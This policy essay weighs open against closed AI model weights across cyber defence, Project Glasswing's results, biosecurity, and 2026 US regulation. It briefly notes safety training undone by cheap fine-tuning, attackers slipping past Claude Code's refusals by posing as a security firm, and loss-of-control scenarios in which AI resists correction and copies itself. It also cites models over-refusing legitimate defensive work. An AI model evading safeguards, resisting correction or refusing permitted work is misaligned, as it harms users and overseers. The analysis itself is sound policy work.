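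If AI greatly increases how many flaws both sides can find, this model favours advocates of wide access in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect of automated searching ambiguous. Attackers gain from early increases in searching, but automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which helps defenders. The model covers only a single round, in which defenders fix every flaw they find and nobody writes new ones. In reality, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them to win.

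*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes companies invest in security. This is a safe assumption for leading technology companies, but much less so for organisations with old systems and small budgets. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose AI can wear down the defender's AI as well as strengthen the attack. The more a defender relies on AI, the more the attacker gains by undermining it, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose some of it by investing more. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

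### One cybersecurity superintelligence or many

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg argues for wide access with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, all systems would become more secure than they are today, because the superintelligence "would help harden and update every system".

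The first half is persuasive. The second half depends on three assumptions, and none of them is about how clever the AI is.

Zuckerberg assumes that defenders act as fast as attackers. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. AI can speed up the writing and some of the checking, but a hospital still has to choose when to restart equipment that patients depend on.

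He also assumes that owners can repair every system. Some devices cannot receive updates, and some of their manufacturers no longer exist. Owners may then have to replace or disconnect these devices, which costs far more than installing an update.

Finally, he assumes that someone is responsible for each system. Much of the world's software includes code that volunteers maintain in their spare time. Giving everyone access to a superintelligence doesn't ensure that anyone will use it to secure a program that nobody looks after.

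Zuckerberg partly allows for these difficulties. He wants leading AI companies to lend engineers to the government to strengthen critical systems, and to share new models while they are still being trained. He accepts that the government should "potentially" have a period of advantage, which would give defenders a head start, but insists that this need not delay public release. He thinks wide access will make systems "definitively" more secure once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. Anthropic, which opposes him on much else, also expects AI to make software much safer in the end, and they disagree mainly about the years before that.

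### How much a head start buys

A simple model shows why the timing matters. Suppose that once defenders have a new capability, the share of systems still exposed to it halves every h days, and that attackers get the same capability L days after defenders. When attackers get it, the share still exposed is

2^(−L/h)

If defenders have a 120-day lead and halve the share of exposed systems every 30 days, 6% of systems are still exposed when the lead ends. If halving takes 180 days, 63% are still exposed.

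| Defenders' lead (L) | Halving every 30 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 days | 25% | 63% | 79% |
| 120 days | 6% | 40% | 63% |
| 240 days | 0.4% | 16% | 40% |

Nobody has measured h for the world's computers, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the value of holding a model back depends on how quickly defenders work. To get the exposed share down to 10%, a developer would have to hold a model back for about 100 days if h is 30 days, and about 600 days if h is 180. Halving h protects as many systems as doubling the delay L, so paying people to install corrections faster can replace a long delay.

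Waiting helps a great deal with systems that people maintain, but hardly at all with old ones they have abandoned. Suppose that owners of 90% of systems halve their exposure every 30 days and that nobody ever repairs the other 10%. About 16% of systems are still exposed after 120 days and about 10% after 240 days, and the share never falls below 10% however long the developer waits. The abandoned systems stay exposed until someone finds them and replaces them or takes them off the network.

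Open models now trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber skills, which gives defenders who can use the closed ones a lead of that length. In the model above, a six-month lead would leave 2% of systems exposed if h is 30 and half if h is 180. Advocates want to close the gap between open and closed models because it leaves users of open models behind, but closing it would also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If a developer published the weights of the world's most capable model on the day it finished training, L would be zero.

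The formula leaves out several things. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so the exposed share can rise again. Some attackers get a capability earlier than others, and a well-funded spy agency will usually have it before a criminal gang. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes the days before everyone has installed it especially dangerous.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

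On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than those on sale. Anthropic kept the model from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

The partners quickly found more than ten thousand flaws that they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included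 more than five times as many fixes as usual in one release. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own product, though Mozilla's fixes are in software that anyone can inspect.

Anthropic also used the model itself to search open-source software, and the public record of that work is less encouraging. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives these figures for November 2025 to 2 November 2026, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

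| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Corrected in the original software | 629 |

By November, maintainers had corrected about one in eight of the reported flaws, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed those corrections. Some reports were only days old, so the share should rise. But it had not improved since May, when maintainers had corrected 75 of the 530 most serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or about one in seven. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since the later one includes less serious flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to correct, but most of the flaws it had reported were still uncorrected,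 so that average presumably covers only the corrected ones.

Human effort is the bottleneck. Outside reviewers have examined only a sixth of the candidate flaws, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Companies fix their own code much faster. Within three weeks of launching a tool that lets business customers search their own software, Anthropic counted over 2,100 fixed flaws. In the model above, h is short for these companies and long for volunteers who receive outside reports.

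The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a third of the number on the dashboard. Between September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and only 15 fixes to the ledger. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on very many devices, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That rejection rate is far higher than the outside firms' results would suggest, but it covers only one project, and the reports had not necessarily gone through those firms.

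KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and found that only part of it holds up. The dashboard understates what defenders gained because outsiders can see only the open-source work, not the corrections that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own software. VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had used only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic. That is consistent with a successful head start, but it could also mean that attackers are slow or that the flaws aren't very useful to them.

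VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the findings. Some may be flaws that Claude found twice, but Anthropic says Claude also finds real flaws that other people have already reported. If different searchers keep finding the same flaws, defenders benefit, because the flaws they find are more likely to be ones attackers know. But the duplicates are a small share of the findings, and nobody has published a comparison of what separate AI tools find in the same program.

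### From a correction to a safe computer

Attackers may still be able to exploit a software flaw after its developers fix it. An Anthropic researcher reported a mistake in Linux that could let an outsider take over some servers without a password. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the Linux developers fixed it in mid-October by changing four lines of code. On 31 October, Red Hat and Ubuntu's maker, two major companies that package Linux for businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and had already seen what looked like people searching for them. There had been no mass attack by early November. Defenders found this flaw before attackers did, but attackers could still use it against systems whose owners had done nothing wrong.

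Owners also have a growing number of fixes to install. In the same month, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux and found 948 working ways for someone with limited access to a machine to take full control of it. The search cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 for each method. A hacking competition has paid $20,000 for one such method. OpenAI is reporting its findings to the developers, starting with the most serious. During the ten-day search, other contributors fixed more than 100 flaws of this kind. A government or a large criminal group with a comparable model could afford the same search, and it would not report what it found.

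Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other AI companies would probably have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. That would give the first partners a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months, counting from April. If the number of exposed systems halved every 180 days, about 40% would still be exposed after 8 months and about 20% after 14.

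In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need such tools. The 200 organisations it had chosen by then are at most about one in a thousand of those that will need them, although many of the 200 maintain software that everyone else relies on.

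Advocates of open weights can fairly object that one company, Anthropic, decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and that it can set the conditions and end the programme. Organisations it leaves out cannot appeal. The head start protects people from criminals by giving Anthropic more of the kind of power these advocates fear. Zuckerberg's plan would put the government in a similar position.

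### Defenders whom closed models refuse

Advocates also argue that closed models fail the people who need them most, and their best example is the break-in at Hugging Face. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg wrote that companies handling security incidents, "like HuggingFace", rely on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but that isn't what Hugging Face reported.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to detect the attack and then investigate it. It first sent records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, on its own computers. It reconstructed the attack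 in hours instead of days, and none of the attackers' data or the stolen passwords left its premises. Hugging Face also says that it closed the flaws the attackers had used, but doesn't say that a model wrote the fixes.

Zuckerberg is wrong about what the open model did but right that it helped. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. But GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct what the attackers had done, even though it was months behind the closed models and the attackers included an unreleased one. This is evidence for having a capable open model available, and weaker evidence that the most capable model has to be open. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

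*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which American student teams defend computer networks. Leading models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request containing words associated with attacks as one with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help strengthening a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. The models refused more often when users explained that they had permission.

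Anyone can claim to have permission, so that last result is less absurd than it looks. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 also said they were working for a security company. A model that only sees text can't tell an honest claim from a false one, so accepting such claims helps attackers, while rejecting them obstructs defenders.

The alternative is to check who the user is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, whose staff do authorised security testing, reports in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that suppliers of closed models regularly refuse such work even with written authorisation. It calls running open weights "currently the only way" to do the work reliably, but would prefer several levels of access, with real accountability for those who get more. Anthropic already has a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals whose identity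 it has checked. Such checks work for a firm that tests systems all year, but are less use to a company that discovers an attack at the weekend and has never applied. Hugging Face therefore advises others to choose a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

### The comparison with open-source software

Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories cite the history of open-source software as evidence for premise 5. Zuckerberg writes that widely used open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find flaws in them, strengthen them and upgrade to the latest version. According to the letter, open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

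The history of open-source software gives accelerationists some support, but less than they suggest. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the research as inconclusive on whether publishing a program's code helps attackers or defenders more. Public code lets many people look for flaws, but doesn't ensure that they will. In 2014 people discovered Shellshock, a serious flaw in a program that comes with Linux and many other systems, though anyone could have read the faulty line since 1989. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* reports that one person does almost all the maintenance on that program, and that 11 of the 23 critical projects in a recent survey have only one or two maintainers.

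AI should help with this, since a model can read every line of a neglected program for a modest price. But the corrections still have to go through those one or two maintainers. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins quotes Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, who thinks the hard part is working with the project after somebody has written and tested a correction, because open source has always depended on trust between people. A maintainer who accepts a stranger's change without checking it could let in an attacker, which is how someone compromised a widely used compression program in 2024.

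A deeper problem with comparing open weights to open-source software is that publishing code lets others examine the thing that needs protecting, while publishing weights gives people a tool they can use on other people's software. The two are alike only when the question is whether the model itself has faults, and even then, unlike with Linux, outsiders' corrections don't reach everyone's copy.

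Attackers and companies have long used free programs to search for flaws automatically, and these programs are a better comparison. Their history mildly supports premise 5, but it is an imperfect guide because the programs only find flaws and a person has to work out the attack, while the best models can do both.

Mishcon de Reya suggests cryptography as a model. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows exactly how a cipher works and design it to be secure anyway, so that only a short key has to stay secret. This is the right aim for computer security, and Zuckerberg's hope for verifiably secure code amounts to the same thing. But most existing software has no such protection, and anyone who knows about a flaw can use it. Until people have rewritten a great deal of this software or proved it correct, knowledge of how it fails will remain dangerous.

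### Biology

Even if wide access favours defenders in computing, it may favour attackers in biology. Amodei made this argument in Anthropic's July statement, in reply to the letter's claims about defenders. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His best-case example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines arrived unusually fast, within about a year, but more than a million people had died by then, and making and delivering enough doses for the world took much longer.

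Defenders can send a software fix to a billion devices in a day, but they have to manufacture a vaccine, test it on people and inject it one person at a time. If vaccination protected half the people still at risk every two years, a 120-day lead would leave 89% of those at risk at the start unprotected, and cutting that to 10% would take more than six years. No developer is likely to hold a model back that long.

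In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders catch up because they can work through a limited number of flaws. Biology may also lack such a limit, since there are many possible threats and a vaccine usually protects against only one or a few of them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that better AI may not close the gap, because even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a threat designed with a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence, but the reasons behind its conclusion are plausible.

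Advocates reply that attackers are rare. Zuckerberg points to the long record of rare attacks, which is the main reason to doubt that one is imminent. But few people have had both the wish and the skill to attack, and capable models could give more people the skill. His plan to change course once harmful cases appear would work for fraud, where the early cases are small, but a contagious virus could do most of its damage before anyone learned from it.

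His proposal to control physical materials is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what information a model can provide. Companies that sell custom-made genetic material, for example, can check who is ordering what. Amodei's scenario assumes that "widely available materials" would be enough. Controls will achieve little if that is true, but otherwise they could block most attackers, whatever models they have. Experts could largely settle this factual question, though not in public. The controls would also have to cover suppliers in nearly every country, since buyers can order from any supplier that doesn't check.

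People can also build some defences before an attack. Scientists can't develop a vaccine until they know the threat, but better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and routine testing of sewage for unusual viruses work against many diseases, including natural ones. In the arithmetic above, defenders can start on these years before attackers get the capability. Zuckerberg asks for faster approval of treatments, which would help after an outbreak starts. He says less about this earlier preparation, which doesn't depend on AI and which governments have so far been slow to fund.

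These replies give reason to think society can limit the harm if it first does several difficult things, but they don't show that wide access favours defenders. Premise 5 is that access itself helps defenders, and nobody has produced good evidence for that in biology. Amodei doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. He wants developers to test models before release and base the decision to release on the results.

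### Speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a response to the timing problem. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he rejected both the indifference to risk that he saw in effective accelerationism and the idea of slowing technology in general. He proposed speeding up technologies selectively, favouring those that make it easier to defend than to attack. He called this d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease, more secure software and hardware, and tools that help people judge whether information is true.

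Buterin shares the advocates' fear of concentrated power, and he prefers defences that don't put anyone in charge. Clean air, for example, protects people without checking their identity. A system that monitors everyone for signs of terrorism might also protect people, but it would give its operators enormous power. Unlike LeCun, Buterin worries about rogue AI. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available compute drastically for a year or two at a dangerous moment.

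The main objection to his proposal is that many technologies serve both sides. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner defend it or help someone else attack it. Bengio and colleagues warn that work on defensive AI can also speed up attacks, sometimes in ways nobody predicted. Publishing a general model's weights therefore doesn't count as speeding up defence, even if defenders benefit, because everyone else gets them at the same time.

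The objection is weaker further along the process. Attackers gain nothing when someone makes it quicker to test a fix and install it everywhere, pays a maintainer to work full time, or rewrites old programs in languages that rule out the most common mistakes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that, because "offence-defence balance" has several meanings, people should spend less effort judging which side it favours and more on shifting it towards defence. These measures do that whichever side is ahead.

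Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a test of Buterin's idea in computing. It met his aim of favouring defence by giving defenders a capability first, but it was not decentralised, because Anthropic chose the defenders. It also put most of its early effort into finding flaws, which AI had already made easy. By June, Anthropic had said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed. Five months later, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

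## From ranking the dangers to deciding on release

Unfixed software flaws add to the risk of publishing a strong model today. Whether that risk is justified depends on how much the release would do against concentrated power. A person can therefore consider concentrated power the greater danger and still oppose a release that would do little to reduce it. Advocates of open weights often argue that developers should publish because concentrated power is the greater danger, without comparing what a particular release would risk with what it would achieve.

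### What it takes to rank two dangers

Ranking two dangers means judging how likely each one is, how bad it would be and how long it would last. Suppose concentrated power has a 20% chance of arising and would last ten years, while a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control has a 5% chance and would do damage for a hundred years. If both do the same damage per year, concentrated power accounts for two expected years of damage and catastrophe for five, so catastrophe ranks first despite being less likely. Where to put effort also depends on how much people can reduce each danger. Halving a 5% risk removes 2.5 percentage points, more than taking one point off a 20% risk.

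The two dangers are hard to rank by duration because either could be permanent. Bad rulers have lost power when soldiers changed sides, when protesters organised faster than the police could find them, when economies collapsed and when foreign armies invaded. A ruler whose soldiers and police were machines that always obeyed would have little to fear from mutiny or secret organising. If that ruler also had much stronger AI than any other country, invasion would be unlikely too. When the ruler died, a successor would inherit the same machines.

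Loss of control could be permanent because a system that had once defeated people's attempts to correct it could probably do so again, especially after copying itself and gathering resources. It would also be permanent if it killed everyone. Loss of control seems a little more likely to be permanent than tyranny, since the people running a regime can quarrel or reform it. This is a guess, because nobody has observed either outcome.

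Both dangers also have mild forms that people can reverse. A court can break up a dominant company, and OpenAI shut down its July agents within days of noticing them. Comparing the mild form of one danger with the extreme form of the other gives a misleading ranking. The best evidence about concentrated power concerns market dominance, but the claim that it is worse than rogue AI usually relies on permanent tyranny, for which the evidence is much weaker. People who go straight from agents cheating on a test to human extinction make the same mistake about rogue AI.

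### What experts have said

Surveys of experts are of limited help. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome but specified the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause, so the answers probably depended heavily on the wording.

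For concentrated power, the survey asked respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved, not how likely they were. More than half chose "substantial" or "extreme" for six scenarios, including authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Researchers evidently take these dangers seriously, but levels of concern can't be compared with probabilities to rank the two dangers. Some respondents may also have counted tyranny as "disempowerment", in which case the probability estimates mix the two. The survey dates from late 2023, before the agents of 2026, and it did not ask how open weights would change the risks.

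Researchers who study these dangers also seldom have to defend their priorities to one another. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety, which mostly anticipates harm from increasingly capable systems, and AI ethics, which deals more with injustice and harm that AI already causes. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. A language model did the scoring, and a technical paper often has no reason to discuss another field, so the figure exaggerates any hostility. Still, it suggests that few researchers have tried to weigh the two sets of dangers together.

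### What a release changes

Suppose that concentrated power is 20% likely, that a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control is 5% likely, and that the two would be equally bad. The table shows what two releases would do.

| | Without a release | A release that cuts concentration by 0.5 points and adds 1 point of catastrophe | A release that cuts concentration by 1 point and adds 0.5 points of catastrophe |
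|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | 20% | 19.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Sum of the two | 25 | 25.5 | 24.5 |

In the middle column, the release does net harm even though concentrated power remains more than three times as likely as catastrophe. In the last column, where the numbers are reversed, the release does good. Someone who believed that catastrophe was 20% likely and concentration 5% likely would reach the same verdict on each release if they agreed about the changes, because the ranking doesn't affect the result.

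Severity does matter. If catastrophe is k times as bad as concentrated power, the release in the last column does more good than harm only if 0.5 × k is less than 1, meaning k is below 2. Someone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as tyranny should reject that release.

Advocates sometimes argue that rogue AI is too unlikely to outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but they then have to explain why it would stay unlikely after developers had published much stronger models. If the chance of rogue AI is 5%, no policy can lower it by more than five percentage points, but a bad policy could raise it by far more.

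The half-points in the table are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and even the direction of one is in dispute. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they assess because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than selling access does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. But their own list includes a reason for doubt. If many applications share a few base models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it, and users of open weights may never install the fix.

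Waiting has value because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a release would do 4 points of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 points of harm. Publishing now does 1.6 points of harm on average. If six months of testing would show which case is true, and the delay itself does 1 point of harm, then waiting and publishing only in the good case does 1.4 points of good on average. With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing now unless the developer is already more than 90% sure that the release is beneficial.

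The calculation assumes that the developer would publish after good results. A company that profits from keeping its model closed may always find a reason for another test. Power could also become so concentrated during the wait that nobody could make the company publish.

### Rules for deciding on a release

The simplest rule leaves the decision to each developer, which is close to what the signatories of the July letter want. Gold (2026) goes further in *An open letter to Dario*, asking Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the race, presumably because companies would invest less in models that their rivals could copy at once. Because the law would not cover internal models, a company whose model could do very valuable work might stop selling it and keep it for its own use, which would concentrate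 power more than the present arrangement does.

Tiered release makes openness depend on what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. They point out that one company can currently publish a model with little evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to open. Meta, for instance, released an advanced model series with open weights without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

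Deciding where to draw the line is difficult. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Gomes objects that the changes that matter most for safety need almost no compute. In one study he cites, researchers undid a closed OpenAI model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A threshold based on training compute therefore doesn't cover people who alter smaller models.

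Tse and colleagues base their tiers on outcomes. "Red lines" are outcomes that developers must not allow, such as serious help with biological weapons, and "yellow lines" are test results that warn a developer it is getting close. They set the warnings earlier for open weights. Filters and account checks reduce the danger from a closed model, so its developer can tolerate a more capable model than a developer who loses those controls by releasing the weights.

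This matters for the rule that Amodei favours, mandatory testing of open and closed models alike. Testers who examined every model with its safeguards on would approve open models whose safeguards a user can remove in an afternoon. If they switched the safeguards off, they would reject closed models that nobody outside the company can use in that state. A fair test would examine each model as the public could use it, which for open weights means after deliberate tampering. Their advocates would call the rule a ban in disguise, but open models would fail more often because of what people can do with the weights.

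A test also has to have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

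Under delayed release, a developer sells access to a model first and publishes the weights some months later. The delay protects people only if defenders use the time to prepare, and the developer alone controls the best version until the delay ends. A government could tie the delay to a condition, such as repairing the most exposed systems, but if the condition is never met, the delay becomes a ban on release.

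Konwinski's research commons, LeCun's Project Tapestry and the national programme that the House committees want would all change who owns the technology by making models public or shared. Gomes adds an international body, with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and safeguards in the chips. The chips would verify what software they were running and limit large unverified workloads. Anyone could then download the weights, but a group would have trouble running them for large-scale misuse. He concedes that older chips lack these features and that the system raises questions about civil liberties. Whoever controlled the verification could also use it to shut down a dissident's computers.

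He argues that restricting AI without offering such alternatives moves its use to places nobody can watch. In a survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. This supports his point about ordinary employees, who want convenience, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous groups, which may be unable to get a forbidden model if no developer has published one.

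### The American dispute of 2026

The United States argued over several of these rules in the second half of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose stretching national security too far in AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The US administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

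Nvidia's letter against restrictions followed on 24 July. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Small companies had the most to lose from a ban. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, head of the Little Tech Association, calling it "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

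Amodei replied on 27 July with a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban on Chinese models because criminals and hostile states are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so it would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping anyone dangerous. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build stronger models than America's.
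- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass safety tests before release. Weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He wrote that the tests, not prior assumptions, should settle whether open models are riskier. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Without China, the rule would stop American open-weight releases but not the Chinese ones that prompted the dispute.

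Amodei had been asking for mandatory testing since June, when he argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supported letting the government block dangerous models, but warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

In November, voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. On 30 November Amodei published five rules for future legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

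1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access that employees have.
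4. A much more capable new model could not help develop later models until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that the waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, and that the fifth rule would let the government stop training if capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. States could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Anthropic planned to wait only 14 days, but it also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

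Amodei again called for chip controls, backing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Together the bills would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that OpenAI supported all three bills. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

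Critics attacked the essay from both sides. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the accelerationist objection that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, and that incumbents would get to write the rules if only companies with many lawyers could follow them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and Stanton quotes Columbia University professor Steven Cohen, who expects the administration to veto any regulation.

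Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath the next day for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He had resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later. Leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned him behind closed doors. They asked how Nvidia's chips had reached China and whether his relationship with a Chinese executive had compromised national security. He denied that it had.

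In his prepared statement, *I take full responsibility*, Huang also defended open models. He said that the freedom to build with AI should belong to all Americans, not to "a handful of companies", and that Americans should be able to use both open and closed models with "rigorous evaluation and ...". On 3 December he gave the Senate Banking Committee a shorter version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), whose passage on open models does not mention evaluation or safeguards.

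On 1 December, Huang and Amodei both opposed treating the choice between open and closed models as a matter of principle, and both wanted some form of evaluation. But Huang did not say who should do the evaluating or what should happen to a model that failed. They disagreed openly about controls on chip sales to China. Huang, whose company would lose sales under the controls, argued that restricting American suppliers gives Huawei, their Chinese competitor, a protected home market to grow in. Both men could be right over different periods, since controls could slow Chinese laboratories for several years while encouraging an industry that no longer needs American chips.

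### How each proposal could concentrate power

Every one of these measures gives someone more power.

| Proposal | How it could concentrate power | How defenders of openness answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | Small firms would depend more on American closed suppliers | Restrict nothing; pay for American open models |
| Chip controls | Most compute would stay with American companies | Sell widely within security limits, or build safeguards into chips |
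| Action on distillation | Leading laboratories would decide who may learn from their models | Punish theft, but keep the technique legal |
| Mandatory tests | Large companies could afford them more easily | Exempt weaker models |
| Power to block a model | Officials could favour friends and punish critics | Regulate harmful uses instead of models |
| Delay before publication | The developer would have the model to itself for longer | Publish at once |
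| Public or shared model | Its sponsors would choose its data and values | Let several groups share control |

The cost of testing is the easier problem. If testing cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the price of a $500 million model, but more than 80% to one that cost $6 million. Amodei's exemption would cover such cheaper models for now. But as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would gradually apply to universities and start-ups. If legislators raised the threshold to keep pace with the frontier, models that were dangerous enough to test one year would be exempt the next. They could avoid this dilemma by keeping the threshold fixed and having the government pay for the tests.

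The power to block a model is harder to make safe. It would belong to the same government that declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute over military use. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That is a sensible condition, but Anthropic's case shows that it might achieve little. The company is still fighting the designation after nine months, and a developer that could not release a model for that long would lose most of the model's value to competitors.

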